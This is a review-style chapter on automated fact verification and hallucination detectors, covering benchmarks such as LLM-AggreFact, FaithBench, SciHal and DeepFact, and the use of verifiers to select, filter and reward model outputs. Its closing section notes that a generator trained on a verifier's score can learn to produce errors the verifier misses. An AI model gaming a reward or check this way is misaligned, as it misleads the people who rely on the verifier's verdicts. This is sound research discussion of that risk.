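| Phi-4-mini, from memory | 96.0 | 63.0 | 51.0 | 69.1 |
| Phi-4-mini, with retrieval | 95.0 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1, from memory | 99.5 | 84.7 | 62.8 | 84.0 |

The small model needed no documents to check well-known facts about cities, but retrieval helped it a lot with obscure and multilingual claims. On average, the larger model did better from memory than the small model did with retrieval, though not on the multilingual claims. Neither model's memory can include events that happened after it was trained, such as a later Wimbledon final.

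### Weighing sources

A system that does use documents can treat the reliability of the source as a separate number. Suppose s is the probability that a document supports the claim, r is the share of claims supported by this source that are true, and b is the share of unsupported claims that are true. Then:

Probability that the claim is true = s × r + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a careful source is right 98 percent of the time (r = 0.98) and 48 percent of unsupported claims are true (b = 0.48), as in Cao and colleagues' summaries. A claim with a support score of 0.95 then has a 96 percent chance of being true, while a claim with a score of 0.05 still has a 51 percent chance. If the source is right only 60 percent of the time, a claim with a score of 0.95 has a 59 percent chance of being true. The calculation assumes that the support score is well calibrated, and it requires an estimate of r for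 each kind of source.

The easiest way to raise r is to search only trusted sources, which worked fairly well in the health trials. Even an accurate report of one study can differ from what most experts conclude, so the DeepFact benchmark, discussed later, distinguishes what a text supports from what scientific consensus supports.

Other systems estimate quality from the text itself. Lioma and Lu (2016), in *A Study of Factuality, Objectivity and Relevance*, trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia's best articles from the rest, partly by how densely they state facts. Adding its score to a search system improved precision by more than 10 percent, mostly on web pages. But the classifier doesn't check whether the facts are true. "Poe was born in Boston" counts as one fact, and replacing Boston with Paris would leave the density unchanged.

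*Enhancing Documents with Multidimensional Relevance Statements in Cross-encoder Re-ranking* (Upadhyay and Pasi, 2023) scores a health page's credibility by its similarity to scientific articles on the same question, adds a sentence stating the score to the page, and gives the result to a reranker. NDCG for the top ten results rose from 0.606 to 0.670 on COVID-19 questions from TREC 2020, and from 0.274 to 0.376 on another set of medical questions, though the sentence's wording had been chosen on that second set. Inserting the number without a sentence helped much less. A weighted average of BM25 and credibility scores beat BM25 alone on the COVID-19 questions but did worse than BM25 on the other set.

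Both gains are in search ranking, so they don't show how well a verifier would judge claims if given the same information. Similarity to scientific articles is also a weak test of correctness, because a page can use a study's vocabulary while stating the opposite conclusion.

When sources disagree, a system can weigh them against each other. If their errors are independent and rᵢ is the probability that source i is right:

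Odds that the claim is true = prior odds × product of rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ) over supporting sources × product of (1 − rⱼ) / rⱼ over refuting sources

Suppose two websites that are each right 70 percent of the time name Toronto as Canada's capital, and a government page that is right 95 percent of the time names Ottawa. Starting from even odds, the Toronto claim has a 22 percent chance of being true. A majority vote and *MiniCheck*'s any-document rule would both accept it. If one website copied the other, they count as a single source and the chance falls to 11 percent.

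This calculation needs a verifier that labels refutation and missing evidence separately. It also assumes independence, which is risky because many pages on a topic can share the same bias, as probably happened in the health trials.

A system can also report a disagreement without trying to resolve it. Lioma and Lu describe an earlier system, Dispute Finder, which searched the web for phrases such as "falsely claimed that" and learned to mark similar claims as disputed. This method warns people about a contested claim even when the reliability of each source is unknown, but only if someone has already disputed the claim in writing.

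## Tests on text written by larger language models

Some of the summaries in LLM-AggreFact come from BART and other models that predate ChatGPT, while verifiers today check text from far stronger models. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder for a small verifier to catch.

One possible reason is that the errors are subtler, such as a missing qualifier where a weaker model would invent a name. Another is that strong generators paraphrase and combine facts more, so even their correct claims look unlike the document. A third is that people give strong generators harder work, with longer or more technical documents. (A generator trained against a verifier may also learn to make errors that the verifier misses, which is a separate problem.)

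These explanations predict different mistakes. Subtle errors should lead to false acceptances. Paraphrase should mostly lead to false alarms, because a supported claim would share few words with its evidence. Long or technical documents could lead to both, but they should cause similar mistakes when a weak generator writes about them. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to change only the generator and keep the verifier and the task fixed.

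### Varying the generator

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models as both generators and verifiers. Fourteen were open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The models answered 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems, all with known answers. Each model then judged eight responses per problem from every generator, half of them wrong where possible.

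As the generators became stronger, the verifiers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted a slightly larger share of the correct ones. As problems became harder, the verifiers accepted fewer of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. So problem difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why the verifiers miss more of the stronger generators' errors, which favours the explanation that those errors are subtler.

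All of these verifiers were general language models following a prompt, so the result may not apply to small models trained for verification. They also had no grounding document. They judged whether the final answer was correct, which can require solving the problem, and on problems of medium difficulty the better solvers were also the better verifiers. Comparing a claim with a passage depends less on the ability to solve problems.

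In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) report small trained verifiers' results separately for each generator. They ran five evaluators, including three versions of MiniCheck, on the validation claims in LLM-AggreFact. The RAGTruth part is the most useful here because six generators did the same tasks. The table shows, for each generator, the percentage of claims that annotators labelled unsupported and the percentage that MiniCheck-7B flagged.

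| Generator | News summaries, unsupported | News summaries, flagged | Answers to questions, unsupported | Answers to questions, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.8 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.6 | 15.7 | 7.0 | 24.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.5 | 17.9 | 7.0 | 27.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.5 | 16.2 | 8.4 | 23.9 |

The flagged claims include real errors and false alarms, so these figures can't show whether MiniCheck-7B missed a larger share of GPT-4's errors. They suggest that a larger share of its alarms are false when the generator is better. Across all six generators, it caught 63 percent of the unsupported claims in the news summaries. If it caught the same share of each generator's unsupported claims, 76 percent of its alarms on GPT-4's summaries were false, compared with 47 percent on Mistral's. At least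 86 percent of its alarms on GPT-4's answers to questions were false, even if it caught every error.

This happens because errors are rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, and it can happen even when the errors aren't subtle. The GPT-4 model in the table dates from 2023. Newer generators probably make even fewer errors on such simple tasks, so if a verifier's false-alarm rate stayed the same, an even larger share of its alarms would be false.

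### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithBench

Vectara, a company that works on retrieval-augmented generation, has used a small verifier to compare new language models since 2023. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe its public leaderboard in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Each language model summarises the same articles, which have a median length of about 217 words. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) then checks each summary, and the leaderboard reports the percentage it flags. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models. It used HHEM-2.1-Open, which has 110 million parameters, a seventh as many as the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck.

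Vectara's researchers and their colleagues built FaithBench to test how well HHEM and other detectors handle modern summaries. It has 75 articles from the leaderboard, each summarized by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Annotators marked the errors and sorted them into three types. An "unwanted" error contradicts the article or has no support. A "benign" error is absent from the article but true according to general knowledge, like Mr Juncker's real title in the earlier example. "Questionable" covers unclear cases. By majority label, 396 of the 750 summaries had unwanted errors, 84 had only benign ones, 67 were questionable and 203 were consistent with the article.

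Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on the unwanted and consistent summaries and on three older collections. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, in percent, when it checked a whole summary at once. The prompt for GPT-4o and o3-mini came from another benchmark, FACTS Grounding.

| Detector | Parameters | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
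| AlignScore | 355 million | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 355 million | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini | Undisclosed | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

The AggreFact summaries come from fine-tuned T5, BART and PEGASUS models, and the RAGTruth summaries from newer, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The three smallest detectors scored 8 to 20 points lower on RAGTruth than on AggreFact, while MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4o scored almost as well on RAGTruth. HHEM's score fell 12 points even though its training data included other examples from RAGTruth. This is consistent with newer text being harder for very small models, but the collections also differ in their articles, annotators and summary lengths. When the same three detectors checked the summaries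 claim by claim, their scores fell only 5 or 6 points, so much of the drop probably came from judging a whole summary at once.

FaithBench's low scores are weaker evidence of how detectors perform on newer text. FaithBench selected articles because several detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, had disagreed about their summaries, so these detectors were bound to do badly on it. MiniCheck-7B was not used in the selection, but articles that some detectors disagree about are likely to be difficult for others too. FaithBench therefore measures how detectors handle hard cases, not their usual accuracy on summaries by the same ten models.

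### FaithJudge

In response to these results, Vectara introduced FaithJudge, which gives a large language model other models' summaries of an article, with the errors marked and classified by people, before it checks another summary of the same article. On FaithBench, the judge gets nine summaries of an article and assesses the tenth.

The next table breaks down the accuracy scores on FaithBench. For FaithJudge, the last two columns come from published counts. For the other detectors, they are estimates calculated from the published balanced accuracy, the macro F1 and the number of summaries with each label.

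| Detector | Unit checked | Balanced accuracy (%) | Faulty summaries caught (%) | Consistent summaries passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 52.6 | 8 | 97 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Each claim | 66.7 | 60 | 73 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Whole summary | 55.7 | 30 | 81 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Each claim | 60.1 | 57 | 63 |
| o3-mini | Whole summary | 68.8 | 44 | 94 |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | Whole summary | 84.0 | 81 | 87 |

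When HHEM checked whole summaries, it passed nearly all of them, including more than 90 percent of the faulty ones. Checking claim by claim raised its catch rate to about 60 percent but also produced many more false alarms. This suggests that the 110-million-parameter model could detect many of the errors, but that they had too little influence on its score for the whole summary.

The annotated examples raised o3-mini's accuracy by 15 points and GPT-4o's by almost 14. They also helped some small models, including Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which scored 71.9 percent, higher than any detector in the study scored without the examples. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did not improve. Some of the gains may come from repeated errors, because different models often make the same mistake about an article, and an annotated error in one summary can reveal the same error in another. FaithJudge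 caught more errors as the number of examples grew.

Benign errors remained a problem. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 benign summaries and flagged the other 34. Neither verdict is clearly wrong, because the added detail is true but unsupported, and the FaithBench annotators often disagreed about such cases.

Tamber and colleagues also compared rankings of the ten generators. FaithJudge put 6 of the 45 pairs in the opposite order from the human labels, while the HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. FaithJudge had an advantage because it ranked the generators on the same summaries the annotators had labelled, while the leaderboard's ranking covers a much larger set of articles.

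FaithJudge can't replace a small verifier in most applications, because it needs human annotations of other summaries of the same document. It suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles, where the same annotations can be reused for every new model.

### Copied errors and paraphrased truths

Godbole and Jia tested how verdicts depend on wording. They measured the overlap between a claim and its document by ROUGE-2 precision:

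ROUGE-2 precision = pairs of adjacent words in the claim that also occur in the document / all pairs of adjacent words in the claim

Suppose the document is "The museum will close for repairs in March and reopen in June." The claim "The museum will close for repairs in May" has seven pairs of adjacent words, and six of them occur in the document, so its overlap is 86 percent even though it is wrong. The claim "Visitors will be unable to enter the building in April" follows from the document but shares no word pairs with it.

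On summaries and long answers to questions, all five evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also rejected more of the supported claims when overlap was low. GPT-4-turbo followed the same pattern as the small MiniCheck models, so small size doesn't explain these errors.

The missed errors don't prove that the evaluators rely on shared words. An unsupported claim that copies most of its wording from the document is usually wrong in only one detail, and even a careful reader who ignored overlap could miss an error as small as a wrong month. The false alarms are also ambiguous, because a claim in entirely new words often requires more inference. Godbole and Jia cite better evidence from a study by Ramprasad and Wallace, which found that edits could raise a claim's score without changing its meaning.

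These results suggest that if stronger generators paraphrase more, evaluators will wrongly flag more of their supported claims. Paraphrase alone wouldn't make the generators' errors harder to catch, since the evaluators did better on unsupported claims with low overlap. If evaluators did miss more errors, the cause would more likely be text that is mostly accurate but has one wrong detail.

### Evidence spread across a document

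Strong generators can also combine facts from distant parts of a long document, which is a problem for verifiers that read only one section at a time. To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran MiniCheck-7B twice on the same claims, once with full documents and once with chunks of about 500 words, keeping the highest chunk score.

On WiCE, which has some of the longest documents, reading in chunks lowered balanced accuracy from 85.3 to 77.3 percent. The verifier rejected 36 percent of supported claims, up from 16 percent, and accepted 10 percent of unsupported claims, down from 14 percent. Averaged over all the data sets, many of which have short documents, false rejections rose from 16.0 to 20.5 percent and false acceptances fell from 30.6 to 27.7 percent.

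Keeping the highest score across chunks gives an unsupported claim several chances to pass, which should increase false acceptances. In this test, the loss of context had a larger effect, because the verifier often rejected a claim when a chunk contained only half of the evidence.

To identify the claims at risk, Godbole and Jia subtracted each claim's highest overlap with any single chunk from its overlap with the whole document. A positive difference means that the claim's wording comes from more than one chunk. For these claims, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10 percent of the time on 8 of 11 data sets. The reverse change occurred in less than 5 percent of cases.

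A longer context window removes this problem, but the verifier still has to combine the facts. Small verifiers also do worse than large models on the multi-step claims in CoverBench and Hover.

How a system finds its evidence can matter as much as who wrote the claim. In ExpertQA, GPT-4 wrote some answers after reading pages from a web search. For others, GPT-4 wrote the answer first, and the system then searched for supporting pages.

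| GPT-4 answers in ExpertQA | Labelled unsupported (%) | Flagged by MiniCheck-7B (%) | Flagged by GPT-4-turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search before writing | 11.7 | 16.7 | 8.7 |
| Search after writing | 22.1 | 74.8 | 52.8 |

The generator is the same in both rows, but the gap between MiniCheck-7B and the annotators grew from 5 points to 53. Pages found after an answer was written may cover the topic without stating the claim. The experts who labelled these answers may also have accepted claims because they knew them to be true, and the ExpertQA labels have other known problems. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from verifier errors, but it does show that a change in evidence could easily be mistaken for a change in generator strength.

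### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Two evaluators with the same balanced accuracy can flag very different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo by dividing the number of claims both models flagged by the number at least one flagged. The overlap was below 50 percent on 5 of 14 data sets, counting the four parts of RAGTruth separately, and below 65 percent on 9. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and rejected 53 percent of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-7B's figures were nearly the reverse.

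Verifiers with similar accuracy on single claims can give very different estimates of how often a generator goes wrong. On one collection of interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck both had a balanced accuracy of about 69 percent on single claims. Annotators found at least one unsupported claim in 49 percent of one generator's summaries, while GPT-4-turbo flagged at least one in 19 percent and MiniCheck in 79 percent.

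If a verifier's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct the estimate. Let F be the share of all claims that it flags, r the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and a the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. The share of claims that are really unsupported, u, is then:

u = (F − a) / (r − a)

If a verifier flags 20 percent of claims (F), catches 70 percent of the unsupported ones (r) and wrongly flags 10 percent of the supported ones (a), then about 17 percent of the claims are unsupported (u). But r has to be estimated from labelled errors, and a strong generator makes few errors to label. If r were estimated at 40 percent from a small sample, the estimate of u would double to 33 percent.

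Godbole and Jia measured MiniCheck-7B's error rates on one generator's claims in RAGTruth's news summaries, then used them to correct its estimates of the share of unsupported claims from the other five generators. The corrected estimates were wrong by 15 points on average, and by 66 points when the rates came from GPT-3.5, which had the fewest errors. The uncorrected estimates were wrong by 4 points. It was more reliable to choose the threshold at which the share of claims flagged matched the share labelled unsupported for one generator. This reduced the average error on all four parts of RAGTruth, for example from 14.4 to 3.4 points on answers to questions. Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy made the estimates worse.

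### Claims from AI research assistants

The SciHal 2025 shared task tested detectors on more technical text. Its organisers took 500 research questions from the logs of an academic assistant, and a retrieval-augmented system answered them from scientific abstracts. Participants labelled claims from those answers as entailed by the abstracts, contradicted by them or unverifiable.

*Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry among nine teams, which combined the votes of three small encoder models. These models had already been trained on entailment data and were then fine-tuned on the task. *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) describes the fourth-placed entry, a single model of the same kind. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the labels, weighted by how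 common each label is.

| Model | Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three small encoders | Trained on the task | 0.60 |
| DeBERTa, fourth place | Trained on the task | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on the task | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompt only | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt with examples | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompt to split the claim | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 0.43 |

The small trained models clearly beat much larger prompted ones, but the test favoured them in two ways. First, it included only claims on which an expert and a detector based on a language model had initially disagreed, so these were probably claims that language models tend to get wrong. Further experts then settled the labels. Second, the labels were inconsistent. Schopf and colleagues found very similar claims with different labels, and details missing from the abstracts sometimes counted as contradictions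 and sometimes as unverifiable. A model trained on the task can learn these labelling habits, but a prompted model has only the written definitions to follow.

Galimzianova and colleagues break down their model's errors on 360 other claims, where its weighted F1 was 0.75. It labeled about a third of the unverifiable claims as entailed (29 of 89), but only about an eighth of the contradicted ones (17 of 137). In one case, the abstracts reported antibiotics in engineered water systems, and the claim extended this to all water sources. Both their model and the prompted Qwen model labeled that claim as entailed.

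Such overstatements look like the subtle errors expected from strong generators. But SciHal can't show how common they are, because the organisers had a language model alter about 75 percent of the claims to introduce chosen types of error. The results show that technical claims are difficult for small detectors even after training on similar examples, but not whether a stronger assistant's own errors would be even harder to detect.

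### When splitting claims helps

Modern generators pack several facts into a sentence, but splitting claims into separate facts and checking each one has given inconsistent results. Splitting lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on SciHal because the model rejected whole claims over small details that the annotators had overlooked. Splitting also slightly lowered MiniCheck's average on LLM-AggreFact, where most claims are already single sentences.

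The Vectara results suggest that splitting is more useful for longer text. All seven trained detectors in that study gained 4 to 14 points on FaithBench when they checked the summaries claim by claim, but MiniCheck-7B lost 2 to 6 points on the other three collections.

Both results make sense if a summary fails whenever any of its claims fails, because false alarms then accumulate across claims, just as false acceptances do across documents. If a verifier wrongly flags 5 percent of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will flag a fully supported summary of eight claims 34 percent of the time. Splitting summaries into claims therefore makes the check stricter, which helps a detector like HHEM that passed almost every whole summary, but can harm one that was already well balanced.

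Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that splitting a claim into parts helps only when each part comes with its own evidence. They split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts, and annotators labelled each part and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. They then prompted Qwen3-14B to judge whether each whole rumour was true or false. In some versions of the test, the model was given a label for each part, either the annotators' or one it had predicted earlier.

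| What the model received | Labels for the parts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim and all its evidence | None | 0.564 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence | Annotators' | 0.587 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence | Annotators' | 0.627 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence | None | 0.581 |
| Parts, each with its own evidence | None | 0.549 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence | Model's | 0.434 |
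| Parts, each with its own evidence | Model's | 0.596 |

The best result came from combining matching evidence with the annotators' labels, which reveal much of the answer. Without labels, matching evidence did worse than leaving the claim whole, so the experiment doesn't support it as a remedy by itself. Matching evidence did limit the damage from wrong labels, since the score fell to 0.434 when the model had its own labels and all the evidence. However, the last two rows varied much more between runs than the others.

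Akhter and colleagues gave the model the parts with all the evidence and no labels in the two other collections they tested. Macro F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and barely changed on the other.

The type of mistake also mattered. A second model, a trained graph network, labelled 35 percent of the parts "unverified", compared with 16 percent for Qwen. It found only 4 percent of the refuted parts, while Qwen found 31 percent. Yet with matching evidence, its labels led to a final score of 0.584, nearly the same as Qwen's. Akhter and colleagues suggest that withholding a verdict does less harm than giving a wrong one. But missing almost every refuted part would be a serious failure in a detector of false claims.

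These tests used human-written rumours and claims from fact-checking collections, so they are only indirect evidence of how small trained verifiers perform on generated text. Generated text poses the same practical difficulty, because a person or a system must find the right evidence for each part before the verifier can judge it.

### Deep research reports

The hardest text in these studies comes from deep research systems, which search the literature and write long reports with hundreds of claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 944 claims from 20 such reports. A claim counts as supported only if the wider literature supports it. Agreement with the cited source isn't enough, because that source may be outdated or disputed, and some claims combine several papers without citing any.

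To measure the reliability of human labels, Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists checked in their own fields. Of these, 23 were supported and 120 contained planted errors, such as an overgeneralisation or a reversal of cause and effect. Without help, the specialists labelled only 60.8 percent correctly, whereas rejecting every claim would have scored 84 percent. Since only 23 claims were supported, at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes must have been on claims with planted errors.

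Huang and colleagues then had the specialists review the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI agents. If an agent disagreed with the current label, a specialist decided which side had the better evidence. The initial round and three rounds of review gave these results:

| Round | Specialists' accuracy on the known answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaided | 60.8 |
| Reviewing an agent built on GPT-4.1 | 80.4 |
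| Reviewing the DeepFact agent with GPT-4.1 | 85.3 |
| Reviewing the DeepFact agent with GPT-5 | 90.9 |

In the first review, the agent was right on about 73 percent of the known answers, and the specialists scored higher, so they weren't simply copying the agents. They switched from a wrong verdict to a correct one for 22 percent of the claims, kept a correct answer when the agent was wrong for 13 percent, and were misled by a wrong agent for 3 percent.

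The DeepFact agent searches for papers, summarises them, queries each one in detail and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. The next table compares it on the 621 test claims with other fact-checking systems, all built on GPT-4.1. Precision and recall are for the supported label.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5 | 71.9 | 37.0 |
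| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0 | 67.7 | 51.2 |
| SAFE | 55.9 | 76.3 | 40.6 |
| FIRE | 58.5 | 69.2 | 58.3 |
| SmolAgents | 68.8 | 58.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 66.7 | 98.9 |
| DeepFact agent | 83.4 | 85.7 | 88.2 |

The first four systems mostly match claims with short search extracts, and they rejected many supported claims when they found no matching text. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every supported claim but, judging from its precision and accuracy, it also accepted roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones.

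The DeepFact agent's lead may be somewhat inflated, because the agent had proposed changes to the benchmark's labels during the reviews. Specialists approved those changes, but the agent's choice of evidence could have influenced their decisions. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates can bias a benchmark towards the systems that propose them, and they plan further expert reviews to limit this.

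None of the systems was a small trained verifier, so the results are only indirect evidence about such models. A model like MiniCheck couldn't do this task alone, because it would need a search system to find the papers and would usually have to combine evidence from several of them. It might still be useful for checking individual passages within a larger system, where cost matters. The DeepFact agent cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced that to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3 percent. MiniCheck cost far less than a cent per check in the earlier price comparison, but the documents were supplied there.

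## Verifiers used to select or reward model outputs

In most of the tests so far, the verifier had no influence on which texts it checked. Developers also use verifiers to pick one answer out of several, to filter training data and to reward a generator during training. In these uses, the error rate from a benchmark may no longer apply, because selecting for high scores favors both answers that the evidence supports and answers that the verifier mistakenly scores highly.

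Training adds a second problem because it changes the generator. Suppose a verifier accepts every false claim of some unusual kind, and that kind makes up 1 percent of the false claims in a benchmark. This weakness adds at most one percentage point to the measured false acceptance rate. But if those claims receive high rewards, training can make the generator produce them often.

### Choosing among several answers

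Suppose all of a generator's answers to a question are false, and the verifier passes each one with probability 0.2. For ten independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. This is the earlier formula for checking one claim against several documents, with answers in place of documents.

Samples from one generator usually resemble each other, which lowers the chance that at least one of ten false answers passes the verifier. If all ten are identical, they get the same verdict and the chance stays at 20 percent. If they contain three distinct answers with independent verdicts, it is 49 percent. The verifier may also pass false answers to some questions more often than to others. Suppose it passes 35 percent of the false answers to half of the questions and 5 percent of those to the other half. The average is still 20 percent. The chance that at least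 one of ten passes is 99 percent for the first half and 40 percent for the second, or 69 percent overall. Correlation lowers the overall risk but concentrates it on particular questions.

A real generator also gives correct answers. In the next example, the generator is correct 60 percent of the time on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half. The verifier passes 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of false ones. The system returns the first answer that passes, or nothing if none passes.

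| Attempts allowed | Correct answer returned (% of questions) | False answer returned (%) | No answer (%) | Returned answers that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 14 | 62 | 63 |
| 10 | 43 | 52 | 5 | 45 |

Making ten attempts nearly doubles the number of correct answers but almost quadruples the number of false ones. Attempts beyond the tenth mostly add false answers to hard questions that would otherwise be left blank.

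*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines programming tasks where the verifier is a set of unit tests, which check whether code runs correctly. Resampling can't lower the chance that a wrong program passes the tests, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing is used. When false positives were penalized, the best number of attempts was often under ten. The same kind of ceiling applies to verifiers of text, though the numbers will differ.

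Manual checks in mathematics gave similar results. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements for different numbers of samples. The automatic scores were too high throughout, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong one through resampling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often, much as in the earlier tests that varied the generator. These findings are compatible because a stronger generator can make so few errors that fewer are accepted overall. For example, if a strong generator is wrong 10 percent of the time and 40 percent of its errors pass, 4 percent of its attempts are accepted errors. If a weak generator is wrong 60 percent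 of the time and 20 percent of its errors pass, 12 percent of its attempts are accepted errors.

### Filtering reasoning before a vote

Voting among several high-scoring answers gives some protection against a single false answer that scores well by chance. Sanyal and colleagues tested their entailment model as a filter for self-consistency, a method in which a language model writes many chains of reasoning and the most common final answer is selected. The language model wrote 40 chains for each multiple-choice question. The researchers turned the question and each chain's answer into a statement, and the entailment model scored how well the chain supported it. They then took the most common answer among the five highest-scoring chains.

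The table shows accuracy averaged over three question sets, one on common sense and two on school science. The middle column shows results with Flan-T5-xxl as a filter, without the researchers' extra entailment training.

| Generator | All 40 chains vote (%) | Filtered by Flan-T5-xxl (%) | Filtered by the entailment model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| Codex | 59.6 | 64.4 | 68.7 |
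| LaMDA | 67.2 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| ChatGPT | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

The average gain was 6.6 points, of which about 4.2 came from Flan-T5-xxl without the extra training. ChatGPT, the strongest generator, gained only 1.7 points. The answers were graded against answer keys rather than by the verifier.

The filter removes inconsistent reasoning but can keep false reasoning that is consistent. For example, one question asks which system breaks down food into cellular energy, and the correct answer is the digestive system. In one reasoning chain, the premise is that respiration does this and the answer is "respiratory". An ideal entailment model would keep that chain, because the false premise supports the false answer.

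The filter may also have used stored knowledge, since an 11-billion-parameter model could score a correct answer higher regardless of the reasoning before it. Scoring the answers without the reasoning would have shown how much of the gain came from stored knowledge.

### Filtering training data

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck to choose training text. Three generators of about 7 billion parameters each wrote ten texts per prompt, and the prompts asked for biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. A language model split the texts into individual claims, a filter removed some, and another language model merged the rest into new training texts.

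One filter kept the claims that MiniCheck classified as supported by a reference text from Wikipedia. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a generator's internal state whether a claim is supported. The researchers trained the probes on labels from MiniCheck. For a fair comparison, both filters kept the same number of claims. These results are for biographies by Mistral-7B, and the claim counts exclude answers in which the model refused to write about the person.

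| Training text | Claims supported (%) | Claims per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 63.1 | 1.2 |
| Openings of Wikipedia articles | 54.9 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Model's own texts, random claims kept | 53.4 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| Model's own texts, MiniCheck filter | 69.5 | 11.2 | 27.6 |
| Model's own texts, probe filter | 76.6 | 10.5 | 29.3 |

The best method more than doubled the share of supported claims, but the answers became much shorter. Multiplying the first two columns gives roughly 19 supported claims per answer before training and 8 after training with the probe filter. Keeping random claims produced a gain of 24 points, compared with 40 for the MiniCheck filter, so much of the latter gain didn't depend on MiniCheck's verdicts.

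Filtering with the probe worked better than filtering with MiniCheck, even though MiniCheck rated only 86 percent of the claims in the probe-filtered training text as supported. The paper's explanation is that the probe selects facts the generator has already learned, so training on them doesn't encourage it to guess. But the probe also favoured shorter, vaguer claims, such as "Raumer published books", and vague claims are easier to support.

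Two annotators rated the detail in 100 of the resulting biographies from 0 to 2, without considering accuracy. The average was 0.95, and both annotators gave the top score to 37 percent. One biography that scored 0 stated only that Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work". The generators answered without documents, so they couldn't copy from a source.

MiniCheck also scored the final answers, so no independent judge confirmed the gains. The researchers tested MiniCheck on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies of 100 people. It was 83.1 percent accurate, compared with 84.3 percent for GPT-4o, 80.3 percent for an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and 75.4 percent for both GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. But the claims came from an earlier collection, so this test doesn't show how often MiniCheck erred on the newly trained models' answers.

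MiniCheck's errors are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Suppose it correctly classified 83 percent of supported claims and 83 percent of unsupported ones before training. For its errors to account for the entire rise from 29.6 to 69.5 percent, it would have had to go from accepting 17 percent of unsupported claims to accepting about 66 percent. However, the models achieved the improvement partly by writing less.

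### Support scores as rewards

The FaithLens verifier was trained partly with reinforcement learning. The same method can train a generator, with a verifier's score as the reward. The verifier's mistakes matter more here than in filtering, because the generator can keep adapting to them.

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) used an entailment model's score as the reward for training a summariser. Human evaluation supported the gains in factual consistency, and other qualities held steady or improved. Both models had 11 billion parameters, and the results suggested that size mattered. The paper also points out that training can't remove errors that the entailment model fails to detect.

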